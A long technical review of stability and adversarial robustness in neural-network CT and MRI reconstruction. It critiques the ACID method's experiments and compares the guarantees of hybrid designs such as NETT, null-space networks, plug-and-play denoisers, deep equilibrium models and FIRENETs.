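ACID succeeded with inserted details and extra data because its loop can correct errors that show up in the residual, the difference between the real data and the data predicted from the image. When Ell-50 receives extra views and corrects for streaks that aren't there, the mistake shows up in this way. Extra views also shrink the null space, so fewer errors can go undetected in the residual.

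A small detail usually leaves a trace in the data, even with DAGAN's 10 percent sampling. If DAGAN erases the detail, the trace stays in the residual, and DAGAN may reconstruct the detail in the next cycle.

Tiny perturbations are a harder test because they can cause errors in the frequencies that the scanner skipped, and those errors don't show up in the residual. Only the sparsity step could correct them, but it has no obvious way to detect a false detail that is as sparse as real anatomy.

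Wu and colleagues removed the iteration, the network or the sparsity step in turn to find out which parts of ACID matter. For a hospital, the most important comparison is the one without the network, because what remains is a form of compressed sensing that needs no training data. ACID consistently outperformed the compressed-sensing methods the team selected, which is evidence that the network contributes useful information about anatomy. This result doesn't show that the information is correct for a patient with unusual anatomy.

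### Settings chosen with the true image known

Wu and colleagues tuned ACID's two main settings, the correction weight $\lambda$ and the sparsity threshold $\varepsilon$, separately for different cases. They could see which settings worked best because they knew the true image each time, whereas a hospital has only the measurements.

The values of $\lambda$ ranged from 0.01 to 60. If a network reconstructed every residual perfectly, ACID would apply 99 percent of the full correction in each cycle at $\lambda = 0.01$, but only 1.6 percent at $\lambda = 60$. One cycle at $\lambda = 0.01$ would reduce the visible error a hundredfold, whereas even a tenfold reduction at $\lambda = 60$ would take about 140 cycles, each of which runs the whole network again. With a fixed number of cycles, $\lambda$ therefore affects how much of the network's first image remains in the final one.

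Using the true image to choose a method's settings can make the method look more accurate than it would be in practice. In the two-pixel example from the previous section, the total error was smallest after one correction, but only someone who knew the true image would have known to stop there. Choosing $\lambda$ by comparing the result with the true image can give the method the same advantage.

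Tuning probably doesn't explain a gain as large as AUTOMAP's 8.2 decibels, but it could explain smaller differences between ACID and other methods. A fairer test would choose the settings on one group of scans and keep them fixed for another. It would also have to include attacked scans, since the best threshold may depend on the strength of the attack.

The MRI tests used simulated data from a single coil. This is the easiest setting for ACID's correction step, because fitting such data cannot magnify measurement errors. With several coils at high acceleration, ACID might produce artefacts like those Zhang and colleagues traced to an unrolled network's data-consistency step, because ACID also adjusts the image to fit whatever remains in the residual.

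With the noisy readings from the first section's two-beam scan, an ACID loop that removed the whole residual would have to produce (−2, 10) instead of the true image (3, 5), whichever network it contained. Stopping early or using a larger threshold could prevent this, but would leave some real detail uncorrected. CT is also ill-conditioned, so the Ell-50 tests cover part of this problem.

The forward model $A$ is also exact in simulation. On a real scanner, patient motion or an uneven magnetic field makes the predicted data slightly wrong even when the image is correct. The loop handles this mismatch the same way as missing anatomy, so it may reduce the residual by adding artefacts to the image.

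### How large the networks' errors were

The convergence argument requires BREN, the condition that a network's error is always smaller in norm than the image it should reconstruct. Wu and colleagues checked it by repeating several of Antun and colleagues' attacks and dividing the norm of each error by the norm of the true image. They report nine ratios, all below 100 percent. Med-50 and MRI-VN, each tested with one perturbation, had ratios of 2.9 percent and 3.5 percent. The ratios for AUTOMAP and Deep MRI rose steeply with the size of the perturbation.

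The table compares these measurements with the limits that the simplified convergence argument would give if the ratio were the same in every cycle. The hidden error is the part of the error in the null space, as a percentage of the true image's norm.

| Network and perturbation | Measured ratio | Corrections needed to guarantee a visible error below 1% | Limit on the hidden error |
|---|---|---|---|
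| AUTOMAP, smallest | 10.4% | 2 | 12% |
| AUTOMAP, second | 23.1% | 3 | 30% |
| AUTOMAP, third | 47.9% | 6 | 92% |
| AUTOMAP, largest | 85.9% | 30 | 607% |
| Deep MRI, largest | 13.3% | 2 | 15% |

AUTOMAP satisfied BREN even under the strongest attack, but the BREN argument then only limits the hidden error to six times the size of the image. The real error may be far smaller, but if ACID produced a good image in that case, this limit wouldn't explain why.

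Deep MRI's ratio of 13.3 percent came from the series of attacks that ended with an almost unrecognisable heart. The image passed the BREN test easily, although a doctor would have rejected it. A network can therefore meet the BREN condition with a low ratio and still produce an unusable image, which is the failure that ACID is supposed to prevent.

The nine measurements also leave out Ell-50 and DAGAN, two of the networks the team used in ACID. All nine come from complete scans, but the argument depends on BREN also holding for the residuals.

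Wu and colleagues used another set of tests to estimate how strongly networks magnify a change. They compared pairs of images, $x$ and $x'$, and calculated

$$\frac{\|N(Ax) - N(Ax')\|_2}{\|x - x'\|_2}.$$

For Ell-50, 500 pairs of ellipse phantoms, with an adversarial perturbation in the second image of each pair, gave ratios from 0.47 to 0.64. For DAGAN, 14,866 pairs of MRI images gave ratios from 1.5 to 12.1. There is no such estimate for AUTOMAP, the network with the largest errors in the table above, because its developers had not supplied enough of the original data and code.

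They describe the ends of each range as lower and upper bounds on the Lipschitz constant. But even the highest observed ratio is only a lower bound, because a pair outside the sample could have a higher ratio.

Ell-50's results show another weakness of this measure. A perfect method would reconstruct both $x$ and $x'$ exactly, giving a ratio of 1. Ell-50's ratio is lower, so by this measure it is more stable than a perfect method, even though the same team presents it as unstable. One likely reason is that Ell-50 fails to reproduce part of the change. Another is that the ratio divides by the change in the image instead of the change in the data, which can hide instability in CT, as Raj and colleagues' argument implies.

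The team also followed the ratio through ACID's cycles in one CT case and one MRI case, and in both it fell steadily and then levelled off. This is evidence in ACID's favour because the loop doesn't always reduce the ratio. In the two-pixel example, the network turns a reading $p$ into $(0.8p, 0.5p)$, so a change of 0.01 in the measured pixel moves its output by 0.0094. ACID eventually turns that reading into $(p, 0.625p)$, so the same change moves the output by 0.0118. The loop has improved the data fit but made the method more sensitive. Two cases are too few to tell how often the loop increases sensitivity with real networks.

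### Random noise

Wu and colleagues next added Gaussian noise to images, simulated scans of the clean and noisy versions, and compared ACID's reconstructions of the two. For CT, they used 500 phantoms and noise with a standard deviation of 11 to 30 Hounsfield units (water is 0 on this brightness scale and air is about −1,000). With Ell-50 inside ACID, the reconstruction changed by at most 0.229 times as much as the image did. For MRI, they used DAGAN inside ACID and tested 14,866 pairs of images, and the reconstruction changed by up to 3.023 times as much as the image did.

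The CT result is good, since a reconstruction should suppress noise. The MRI result is harder to interpret. If the scan recorded 10 percent of k-space, white noise in the image changed the data by only about $\sqrt{0.1} = 0.32$ times the size of the noise. A reconstruction that filled the missing frequencies with zeros would change by the same amount. In the worst MRI pair, ACID's output changed more than nine times as much as the data, even though nobody had searched for a harmful perturbation. That pair was the most extreme of almost 15,000, so ACID did better on most scans.

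ACID's 3.023 and DAGAN's 12.1 are not directly comparable, so they do not show that the loop made the network four times as stable. The team measured 3.023 with random noise. It measured 12.1 when estimating the bare network's Lipschitz constant, a test that used adversarial perturbations at least for Ell-50. A fair comparison would use the same image pairs for both methods.

### Attacking the whole system

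Many of the perturbations in the ACID experiments were designed to attack the neural network inside ACID. The results show that ACID can repair the damage these perturbations cause. But an attacker who knew about ACID would use an adaptive attack, with a perturbation designed against the whole defended system.

Suppose a network has two weak points. One small change in the data makes a measured pixel three units too bright for each unit of change, and another makes an unmeasured pixel two units too bright. An attack designed against the bare network targets the measured pixel, because the error there is larger. If its corrections are small enough, ACID removes this error and appears to have defeated the attack. An attack designed against ACID would target the unmeasured pixel, where the loop has no data to correct the error.

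Wu and colleagues developed an adaptive attack. It uses Antun and colleagues' method, but maximises the change in ACID's final image instead of the change in the network's output.

The difficult part is to calculate the gradient through the loop. Each image affects the next one in two ways: ACID carries it forward as the starting point for the correction, and it also uses the image to calculate the residual. The altered measurements enter every residual too. Let $J_k$ describe how the image after $k$ corrections responds to a small change in the data. Differentiating ACID's formulas gives

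$$J_{k+1} = D_k\left[J_k + \frac{1}{1+\lambda}\,N'_k\,(I - AJ_k)\right],$$

where $N'_k$ describes the network's response to a small change in its input and $D_k$ does the same for the sparsity step. The $J_k$ at the start of the bracket is the effect through the image carried forward. The term $I - AJ_k$ is the effect through the residual, with $I$ for the altered measurements and $-AJ_k$ for the altered prediction.

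The attack carries gradients back through every cycle, as backpropagation does through the layers of a network. Using only the last cycle would give badly misleading gradients. For example, if a single pixel is measured directly and the network is perfect, a change of 1 in the reading changes ACID's final image by 1. At $\lambda = 60$, the reading's direct effect in the last cycle accounts for only 1/61 of that change, so a gradient from that cycle alone would miss more than 98 percent of it.

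The sparsity step could also hide the gradient from an attacker, as soft thresholding does when it sets wavelet coefficients to zero. ACID's total-variation step is easier to test because at least half of a small change to one pixel remains in that pixel after the step, so the attacker still gets a useful gradient.

The search stops when it reaches a maximum number of iterations or when the perturbation's total size exceeds that of the one used against the bare network. The size limit makes the comparison reasonably fair, since ACID doesn't have to resist stronger perturbations than the network did. But stopping there is a poor choice, because Wu and colleagues' rule can end the search while the damage is still increasing, and the iteration limit can end it even earlier. An attack with a fixed size limit would shrink the perturbation back to that limit and keep looking for a more harmful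 one of the same size.

Like Antun and colleagues' original attacks, this one changes the image instead of the data, so it may miss some failures in CT.

Wu and colleagues attacked five images in this way and concluded that ACID as a whole is resilient. Five images are too few to establish a low failure rate, even if the attack was as strong as possible and ACID withstood it every time. A method that failed on 45 percent of images would still pass five independent tests about one time in 20.

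The strength of the attack is a bigger uncertainty than the number of images. In research on image classifiers, many defences withstood their designers' attacks but failed when other researchers designed attacks specifically for them. Often the defence had made the gradient useless to the attacker without removing the harmful perturbations. ACID's designers avoided the most obvious version of this mistake by differentiating through the whole loop, but an attack with a correct gradient can still miss more harmful perturbations. Gandikota and colleagues' CT attacks also used full gradients, yet perturbations tailored to each scan in 20 steps did less damage than a single perturbation shared by 100 scans.

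A similar check would be useful for ACID. An adaptive attack should do at least as much damage to ACID as a perturbation of the same size made for the bare network, because the adaptive search could have found that perturbation too. If it does less, the search has not found the worst case. Researchers could also start the search from several perturbations, including the one that worked best against the bare network, and keep the most harmful result.

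Because of these objections, the experiments are much better evidence that ACID repairs known failures of particular networks than that it resists a determined attacker. The objections do not show that ACID is unstable. The whole-system attack also searches for the largest total change, whereas Morshuis and colleagues distorted knee injuries in the reconstructed images far more when they targeted a small region. ACID could therefore be less resistant to a targeted attack on a lesion than to an untargeted one.

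### Evidence from ACID's own designers

All of these experiments come from the team that designed ACID. The team filed an invention disclosure in August 2020 and a US patent application a year later. It reported these filings in the published paper while declaring no competing interests. This makes tests by other teams more valuable, though it is no reason to reject the results. Wu and colleagues released their code, trained networks and test data, so other researchers can attack the same system without rebuilding it.

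Two members of the ACID team later co-wrote a review, published in March 2023, of low-dose CT methods that combine physics with learning. In it, Xia, Shan and colleagues still listed instabilities among the major barriers to using deep learning in low-dose CT. They were referring to networks that denoise images or learn the whole reconstruction from examples, so their statement doesn't contradict the ACID results, but it suggests that ACID had not solved the problem for the field as a whole. They also described a growing trend towards building the physics of the scan into the network, whereas ACID keeps the physics outside it.

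## Other hybrid methods and what is proved about them

ACID puts an already trained network into a loop, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their argument that it converges is not rigorous. Other teams first restricted what the network can do so that they could prove a theorem about the result. These theorems guarantee different things, but papers use the same words, such as "stable" and "convergent", for several of them.

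### Three different guarantees

Suppose a method computes the images $x_1(y), x_2(y), \dots$ from measurements $y$ and ends with the image $G(y)$. It converges if $x_k(y)$ approaches $G(y)$ as $k$ grows. It is stable if its Lipschitz constant $L$ is modest, so that similar data always give similar images. It is accurate if

$$\|G(Ax^*+e)-x^*\|_2 \le t + C\,\|e\|_2$$

with a small $t$ and a modest $C$, for every true image $x^*$ that a patient might have.

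A solver that exactly inverts the two-beam scan from the first section converges for any pair of readings, but it magnifies some errors about 200 times. A program that always returns the same image of an average patient converges and is perfectly stable, but its images are wrong. A method that is accurate in the sense above is also stable to a degree, because noise $e$ can move its image by at most $2t + C\|e\|_2$.

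Mathematicians also use "convergence" to mean that the reconstruction approaches a particular image as the noise shrinks to zero. Hospitals can't eliminate noise, and that image may not be the true image of the patient.

### What a convex regulariser can guarantee

A regulariser $R$ is convex if the penalty for the average of two images is never higher than the average of their penalties. TV and the wavelet penalty are convex. An input-convex network can also learn a convex penalty from earlier scans, because restrictions on its weights and activation functions ensure that its output is always a convex function of the image.

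Auras and colleagues point out that learned convex penalties obey the same stability inequality as TV, but that its distance term $D_R$ may be hard to interpret. The term becomes easy to interpret if $R$ is strongly convex, which means that $D_R(x_1,x_2) \ge m\|x_1-x_2\|_2^2$ for some $m > 0$. Adding $\tfrac{m}{2}\|x\|_2^2$ to any convex penalty achieves this. The inequality then gives

$$\|x_1-x_2\|_2 \le \frac{\|y_1-y_2\|_2}{\sqrt{2m}}.$$

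This limit holds for every linear scan, even one with a huge null space. But it only compares two reconstructions with each other, and the true image doesn't appear in it. Inserting $L = 1/\sqrt{2m}$ into Gottschling and colleagues' trade-off gives the cost in accuracy. For any two images $f$ and $f'$, the method's error on at least one of them is no smaller than

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\|f-f'\|_2 - \frac{\|Af-Af'\|_2}{\sqrt{2m}}\right).$$

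For example, a scan of the image $(a, b)$ might give the single reading $a + 0.01b$, so that the images (1, 0) and (1, 1) give readings of 1 and 1.01. With $m = 0.5$, the method never magnifies an error in the data, but it is wrong by at least 0.495 on one of the two images. Reducing that error to 0.05 requires lowering $m$ to about 0.00006, and the guarantee then allows errors in the data to be magnified up to 90 times.

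For Tikhonov regularisation, the simplest strongly convex method, the trade-off has an exact form. *Stability of Image-Reconstruction Algorithms* (del Aguila Pla, Neumayer and Unser, 2022) derives a formula for how much the method magnifies data errors. With weight $\lambda$, the magnification is $s/(s^2+2\lambda)$ in a direction that the scan shrinks by a factor $s$. The method keeps only a fraction $s^2/(s^2+2\lambda)$ of the true detail in that direction. If $s = 0.01$ and $\lambda = 0.005$, the magnification is about 1, but 99 percent of the detail is lost. Keeping half of the detail at the same $s$ raises the magnification to 50. Auras and colleagues saw the same effect when they attacked Tikhonov reconstructions of one-dimensional signals. Strong regularisation resisted the attack but oversmoothed the signal, while the weight that gave the best accuracy left the method very susceptible.

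Convexity also limits what a penalty can learn. Suppose half of the training patients have the two-pixel image (3, 5) and half have (5, 3), so a sensible penalty gives both the same value. A convex penalty can't give their average, (4, 4), a higher value, although no training patient had that image. All three images fit a one-beam reading of 8, so (4, 4) will always be at least as good a solution as either real anatomy. Auras and colleagues consider this a strong argument for non-convex penalties, even though the mathematics is harder.

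### NETT: a learned penalty that need not be convex

NETT, short for network Tikhonov, is a family of methods with such a penalty. Antholzer and Haltmeier (2021), in *Discretization of Learned NETT Regularization for Solving Inverse Problems*, describe how to build one. They train a network $\Phi$ on good images, which it should return unchanged, and on the same images with reconstruction artefacts, which it should repair. One possible penalty is then

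$$R(x) = \|x-\Phi(x)\|_2^2 + \mathrm{TV}(x).$$

If $x$ contains artefacts, $\Phi$ changes it a lot and the penalty $R(x)$ is large. After training, a solver searches for the image that minimises the data misfit plus $\alpha R(x)$. The misfit term contains the physical model of the measurement, and the network is used only to measure how plausible an image is.

Antholzer and Haltmeier prove three results under technical conditions. First, a minimiser always exists. Second, if a sequence of measurements approaches $y$, the corresponding minimisers have at least one limit point, and every such limit point is a minimiser for $y$. Third, if the noise vanishes while $\alpha$ shrinks more slowly than the misfit that the noise causes, the reconstructions approach an image that fits the clean data and has the lowest penalty of all images that do. Their version of the theory also allows for a finite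 pixel grid and for approximate versions of the forward model and the network, as long as these approximations improve as the noise vanishes.

The second result is a much weaker form of stability than a Lipschitz constant, because the output can still jump. For the reading $a + 0.01b$, consider the penalty

$$R(a,b) = (a-1)^2 + b^2(1-b)^2,$$

which is zero for both (1, 0) and (1, 1). If the reading is just below 1.005, the best image has a dark right-hand pixel. Just above 1.005, the pixel is bright. At exactly 1.005 there are two equally good images, so the theorem holds even though an arbitrarily small change in the data can switch the pixel on.

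In return, this penalty recovers both (1, 0) and (1, 1) from clean data, which no strongly convex penalty with a modest magnification can do. The clean readings, 1 and 1.01, are each 0.005 from the jump, so noise below that level does little harm, but an attacker who can exceed it controls the right-hand pixel.

The third result leads to the true image only if that image has the lowest penalty among the images that fit the measurements. The reconstruction for a patient with rare anatomy can therefore be wrong even without noise. The theorems also concern the best image overall, but with a non-convex penalty, a solver may stop at an image that is only better than similar ones.

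### Networks confined to the null space

A clean-up network can spoil the parts of an image that the scanner measured correctly. Schwab, Antholzer and Haltmeier (2018), in *Deep Null Space Learning for Inverse Problems*, prevent this by letting the network change only what the data cannot show. A classical method first computes an image $z$, and the network $N$ then adds to it:

$$x = z + (I - A^{+}A)\,N(z).$$

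$A^{+}$ is the pseudo-inverse of $A$, and the matrix $I - A^{+}A$ removes everything from $N(z)$ that would affect the measurements, so $Ax = Az$ whatever the network has learned. In single-coil MRI, the network fills in the skipped frequencies and does not change the measured ones.

Schwab and colleagues prove that the distance between the final image and its target is at most $L$ times the distance between the classical image and its own target, where $L$ is the Lipschitz constant of the network step. As the noise vanishes, the classical error vanishes too, so the final image converges to its target. They also show that, for images of a certain smoothness, the error bound shrinks in proportion to the square root of the noise level.

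The target is the image that the network would produce from perfect data. If the scanner measures only the left of two pixels and the network turns a reading of 1 into (1, 0.8), a patient whose true image is (1, 0.5) gets the wrong image no matter how good the scan is. The theorem guarantees recovery of the true image only if the network can produce it, and the network can produce only one image for each set of clean measurements.

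The theorem guarantees little about stability, as attacks on Deep MRI show. That network's last layer restores the measured frequencies, so it has exactly the form of the equation above, with $z$ as the zero-filled image. Its standard layers give it a finite Lipschitz constant, which is all the theorem requires, yet tiny perturbations ruined its heart images. A constant of 100 would satisfy the theorem and still allow an error of 1 percent to grow to 100 percent.

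One remedy is to suppress noise in the classical step, before the network can magnify it. *Ambiguity in Solving Imaging Inverse Problems with Deep-Learning-Based Operators* (Evangelista, Morotti and colleagues, 2023) runs a few iterations of a Tikhonov solver first and proves that the combined magnification is at most the product of the solver's and the network's. If the solver reduces the noise to a tenth and the network magnifies changes fivefold, the combined factor is at most 0.5. In tests on blurred photographs, this method gave the most reliable balance of sharpness and robustness. In a medical scan, the solver would also suppress faint detail, which the network would then have to supply from its training.

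The two-beam scan is badly ill-conditioned but has no null space, so a null-space network cannot change its reconstruction. For such cases, *Big in Japan* (2018) introduced regularising networks, which may also change components that the scanner measured too weakly to be reliable. As the noise falls, the data determine more of these components, and in the limit the network can again change only the null space. This makes the network more useful, but a radiologist can no longer assume that the image still contains everything the scanner recorded.

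### Denoisers that do not magnify differences

Plug-and-play methods keep the classical loop and put a trained denoiser $H$ where the sparsity step was:

$$x_{k+1} = H\!\left(x_k - \alpha A^H(Ax_k - y)\right).$$

Engineers train the denoiser $H$ on noisy and clean images without reference to a particular scanner. An arbitrary denoiser can make the loop diverge, so many convergence proofs require the denoiser to be non-expansive, meaning that denoising never moves two images further apart.

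van Gogh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2022), in *Iterative phase contrast CT reconstruction with novel tomographic operator and data-driven prior*, built such a denoiser for an experimental breast CT scanner. The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is an upper bound on the whole network's constant, so during training they penalised this product whenever it exceeded 1. It ended at 0.99 for a U-Net with 7 million parameters. Some layers still magnified differences and others compensated, which gave much better denoising than restricting every layer separately.

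On simulated data, the constrained method scored 30.5 decibels, better than total variation (24.7) but well below a network that cleaned up a filtered back-projection (35.3). On a real tissue specimen, where there was no true image for comparison, the constrained method gave almost twice the contrast-to-noise ratio of the clean-up network. Reconstruction took about two hours. The team presents its convergence analysis only as motivation, because the analysis assumes noiseless data, treats the denoiser as an exact projection onto the set of clean images, and relies on an unproved property of the solver.

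A loop that provably converges can still be very unstable if its denoiser is only non-expansive. For example, a denoiser that returns every image unchanged is non-expansive, and with it the loop slowly computes the exact inverse of the two-beam scan, including the 200-fold magnification. Stability requires a denoiser that brings images strictly closer together. If the denoiser shrinks the distance between any two images to at most a fraction $c$ of its original value, $A$ never lengthens an image and $\alpha = 1$, then the loop magnifies data errors by at most $c/(1-c)$. This bound is 9 for $c = 0.9$ and 99 for $c = 0.99$.

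A smaller $c$ makes the reconstruction less accurate. The simplest such denoiser multiplies every pixel by 0.9. With this denoiser, the loop makes a directly measured pixel 10 percent too dark and an unmeasured pixel black.

### Deep equilibrium models

An unrolled network learns its denoiser as part of the whole reconstruction, which usually gives better images than using a separately trained one, but memory limits how many rounds engineers can train. A deep equilibrium model repeats a single round until the image stops changing. Training computes the gradient from the final image alone, using the fact that another round would leave it unchanged, so memory use doesn't grow with the number of rounds. The gradient is correct only if the loop converges.

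Pramanik, Zimmerman and Jacob (2022), in *Memory-efficient model-based deep learning with convergence and robustness guarantees*, designed such a model for MRI. One round is

$$x_{k+1} = (I+\alpha\lambda A^HA)^{-1}\left[(1-\alpha)\,x_k + \alpha H(x_k) + \alpha\lambda A^Hy\right].$$

The bracket mixes the current image with its denoised version and adds the data. The inverse then brings the result closer to agreement with the measurements. The method requires $H$ to have a Lipschitz constant of $1-m$, with $m$ between 0 and 1. This makes the operator $x - H(x)$, which estimates the noise in an image, monotone, which gives monotone operator learning its name.

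If $\alpha$ is at most 1, each round multiplies the distance between the images from two different starts by at most $1-\alpha m$. For $m = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, this factor is 0.95, so the distance at least halves in about 14 rounds. The loop therefore converges to the same image from any start, even if the scan has a large null space.

Pramanik and colleagues also prove that the change in the final image is at most a fixed multiple of the change in the data, and that this multiple grows as $m$ shrinks. The calculation for convex regularisers gives the same kind of bound, because $x - H(x)$ now takes the place of the penalty's gradient. The multiple is then $\sqrt{\lambda/(2m)}$, or 2.2 for $\lambda = 1$ and $m = 0.1$. According to *Accelerated parallel MRI using memory efficient and robust monotone operator learning (MOL)* (2023), compressed sensing with a convex penalty offers similar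 guarantees of uniqueness, convergence and stability. The same limitation therefore applies. With a multiple of 2.2, the error on one of the images (1, 0) and (1, 1) is at least 0.489, however good the training.

In experiments, the model matched unrolled networks of similar size while using a tenth of the memory, but it took about 2.5 times as long per image. Pramanik and colleagues also report that it withstood adversarial and Gaussian noise better than existing unrolled networks and a U-Net.

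Multiplying the layers' constants overestimates how much a network can magnify a change in its input, so enforcing the limit this way restricts the denoiser more than necessary. Pramanik and colleagues got better images from a second version that only estimates the constant, but the guarantees don't strictly apply to that version. They report that the two versions were about equally robust, so the evidence for the second version's robustness is again experimental.

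They also state that the loop diverges at $\alpha = 1$, the setting used in MoDL, unless the denoiser's constant is below 0.24. But the factor $1-\alpha m$ above implies that any constant below 1 is enough for convergence if it holds exactly. The divergence they observed may have come from denoisers that met their limit only approximately.

### Correcting a network's output afterwards

Unrolled and equilibrium models have to be trained with their physics steps in place. Vella and Mota (2020), in *Overcoming Measurement Inconsistency in Deep Learning for Linear Inverse Problems*, instead take the finished output $w$ of any network and solve

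$$\min_x\; \mathrm{TV}(x) + \beta\,\mathrm{TV}(x-w) \quad\text{subject to}\quad Ax = y.$$

The solution fits the data exactly and has few edges, which are similar to those in $w$. Unlike ACID, this method uses the network only once. The problem is convex, so standard solvers converge.

Vella and Mota also argue that networks will usually produce images that don't match the measured data. They prove a lower bound on the probability of a mismatch, based on the average and the largest possible mismatch. The bound is weak, though. If the average squared mismatch is a tenth of the largest, the bound guarantees a mismatch in only about 2 percent of scans.

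Their experiments are better evidence for the correction. On 164 brain slices from one person, scanned with 12 coils, it raised MoDL's average score from 39.06 to 45.96 decibels. The gain was large even though MoDL already enforces agreement with the data in every round, because that step only weighs the data against the denoised image. CRNN, a network for heart scans, already fitted its data almost perfectly but scored only 24.08 decibels because of errors in the part that the scanner had not measured. The correction raised its score to 25.45 decibels.

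For that part, the result depends heavily on $\beta$. Suppose the one-beam reading is 8 and the network's image has a right-hand pixel brighter than the left by 2. The beam doesn't measure this difference, so it depends only on the two TV terms. With $\beta = 0.8$, the value used for CRNN, the best image is (4, 4), and the difference disappears whether it was real or false. With $\beta$ above 1, the difference is kept in full. At $\beta = 1$, the value for MoDL, every difference from 0 to 2 is equally good. In a full image, neighbouring pixels and other measurements also affect the result, but no theorem establishes which hidden details will survive.

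Vella and Mota added no noise to their test data and did not attack the method. An exact fit to noisy or attacked data would reproduce the error, and in the two-beam scan would magnify it. They mention a variant that allows a mismatch with the data up to the noise level, which would be the sensible choice for an ill-conditioned scan.

### Networks that exist but that nobody can compute

A neural network can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired, so if a stable and accurate reconstruction method exists, some network can approximate it. Colbrook, Antun and Hansen (2022), in *Can stable and accurate neural networks be computed?*, proved that training may still be unable to find that network.

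They studied networks that should solve standard compressed-sensing problems, such as finding the image with the smallest sum of absolute values that fits the data. The training algorithm receives the measurements and the matrix $A$ as precisely as it likes, but never with infinite precision. For any whole number $K$ of at least 3, there are classes of well-conditioned problems for which all of the following hold:

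- No algorithm can compute a network that is correct to $K$ digits for every problem in the class, and a randomised algorithm can't do so with a probability above one half.
- An algorithm can achieve $K-1$ digits, but no fixed amount of training data is always enough.
- An algorithm can achieve $K-2$ digits from a single training example.

A small example shows how the impossibility arises. Suppose the only reading is 0.003, from a beam that weights the left pixel by 1 and the right pixel by slightly more or slightly less than 1. If the right pixel's weight is larger, the solution puts all the brightness in the right pixel and is almost exactly (0, 0.003). If it is smaller, the solution is (0.003, 0). In both cases a trivial network gives the correct answer.

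But an algorithm that has read a million digits of the weight and found no difference from 1 must eventually stop and output an image. That image is at least 0.0021 away from one of the two solutions, so the algorithm can't guarantee an error below 0.001. Choosing between the two solutions at random would be right half the time. Even a blank image has an error below 0.01.

Colbrook and colleagues confirmed the effect with 8,000 training examples and a matrix that takes 19 measurements of 20 unknowns. They tested a trained version of the soft-thresholding loop and their own type of network, described below. In a case where the theorem rules out an error of 0.1, the two networks had errors of 0.30 and 0.26, and more precise data did not reduce these errors.

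The theorem is about finding the exact minimiser, which is a stricter aim than producing a good image. In the example, both candidates fit the data and are almost equally sparse, so neither is clearly the better solution. The barrier arises because two quite different sparse images have nearly the same measurements, and a scan that rules out such pairs also removes the barrier.

### How FIRENETs work

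The condition that Colbrook and colleagues use is the robust null space property. In its simplest form, it requires that for every vector $x$ and every set $\Delta$ of at most $s$ positions,

$$\|x_\Delta\|_2 \le \frac{\rho}{\sqrt{s}}\,\|x_{\Delta^c}\|_1 + \gamma\,\|Ax\|_2,$$

where $x_\Delta$ contains the entries in $\Delta$, $x_{\Delta^c}$ contains the rest, $\gamma$ is positive and $\rho$ lies between 0 and 1. For a vector in the null space the last term is zero, so its $s$ largest entries can't dominate. The vector has to be spread over many positions and can't look like the difference between two sparse images. The one-beam scan fails this test. Its null space contains (1, −1), and with $s = 1$ the condition would require $1 \le \rho$.

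For images, the entries are wavelet coefficients. The full version sets a separate sparsity limit for each wavelet scale, because ordinary images have many large coefficients at coarse scales and few at fine ones. Colbrook and colleagues give a random strategy for sampling Fourier measurements, the kind MRI takes, under which the property holds with high probability.

Now let $f(x) = \lambda\|x\|_1 + \|Ax-y\|_2$ be the function that the solver minimises. If the property holds, then for the true coefficients $x$ and any candidate $z$,

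$$\|z-x\|_2 \lesssim d_s(x) + \|Ax-y\|_2 + \left[f(z)-f(x)\right],$$

where $\lesssim$ means "at most a constant times" and $d_s(x)$ is the distance from $x$ to the nearest sparse vector. The second term is the noise. A solver that keeps lowering $f(z)$ must therefore approach the true image, up to the noise and the departure from sparsity. Without the property, a candidate could have an almost perfect $f(z)$ and still be far away, as in the example with the reading of 0.003.

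The solver is a primal-dual iteration, which updates the image together with a vector $v$ that tracks the direction of the data misfit. In its standard form, one step is

$$x_{k+1} = S_{\tau\lambda}(x_k - \tau A^Hv_k), \qquad v_{k+1} = P\!\left(v_k + \kappa\left[A(2x_{k+1}-x_k)-y\right]\right).$$

$S$ is soft thresholding, $P$ shortens $v$ to length 1 if it is longer, and $\tau$ and $\kappa$ are step sizes. Each line multiplies by a matrix and then applies a simple nonlinear function, as a layer of a neural network does, so writing out a fixed number of steps gives a network.

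Such a solver usually needs ten times as many steps to make the remaining gap in $f$ ten times smaller. Colbrook and colleagues avoid this by restarting the solver from its current image after a fixed number of steps, with settings rescaled to the smaller remaining error. Each restart shrinks the error by a constant factor. They call the result a Fast Iterative REstarted NETwork (FIRENET). After $n$ restarts, its error is at most a constant times $\delta + e^{-n}$, where $\delta$ accounts for the noise and the lack of sparsity.

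This theorem provides all three guarantees, for images that are nearly sparse and scans that have the null space property. But a FIRENET isn't trained on data from earlier patients. Its weights follow from the forward model, the wavelet transform and a few constants, so it is compressed sensing in the form of a network. Its accuracy is limited by how nearly sparse the patient's anatomy is, and it lacks the learned knowledge of anatomy that makes trained networks attractive.

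The constants in the condition are also hard to determine for a given scanner. In *Restarts subject to approximate sharpness* (2023; final version 2025), Adcock, Colbrook and Neyra-Nesterenko generalised the restarts so that the solver searches a grid of possible values and doesn't need to know the constants. They tested this on problems including TV reconstruction from Fourier data.

### Attacks on FIRENETs

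Colbrook and colleagues attacked a FIRENET with the method that had worked against AUTOMAP, using the same brain image and the same 60 percent of k-space. The perturbations were at least as large as AUTOMAP's, and the team tuned the search much more thoroughly, but the reconstruction stayed good, with an error at most of the same order as the perturbation. They concede that other attacks might do better, so they rely more on the theorem than on this test. In *Stable and Accurate Neural Networks*, Colbrook shows good reconstructions from only 15 percent of the measurements with 2 percent random noise, which is a milder test than an attack.

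They also used a 25-layer FIRENET to repair AUTOMAP's damaged image, and the output was good again. A FIRENET's error limit shrinks with every restart wherever it starts, so with enough layers it would give nearly the same image from a blank start. The experiment is therefore weaker support for hybrids than it seems, because it shows that the FIRENET works but not that AUTOMAP contributed anything.

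A third experiment compared how much detail networks lose when they are made stable. The team trained two U-Nets on images of ellipses, one with noisy measurements and one with noise-free measurements. The U-Net trained with noise withstood the attack, but it almost completely washed out a small detail of a kind absent from its training images. The FIRENET withstood an attack designed against it and kept the detail.

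The table compares what the theorems guarantee. "No" means that the design itself doesn't provide the guarantee, but a particular trained network may still do well.

| Design | Learned from earlier scans | Iteration converges | Stable | Accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly convex regulariser | the penalty | yes | yes | no |
| NETT | the penalty | solver may stop too early | jumps are possible | as noise vanishes, if the truth has the lowest penalty |
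| Null-space network | the unmeasured part | no iteration needed | only up to the network's own constant | as noise vanishes, for images it can produce |
| Non-expansive denoiser in a loop | the denoiser | under further conditions | no | no |
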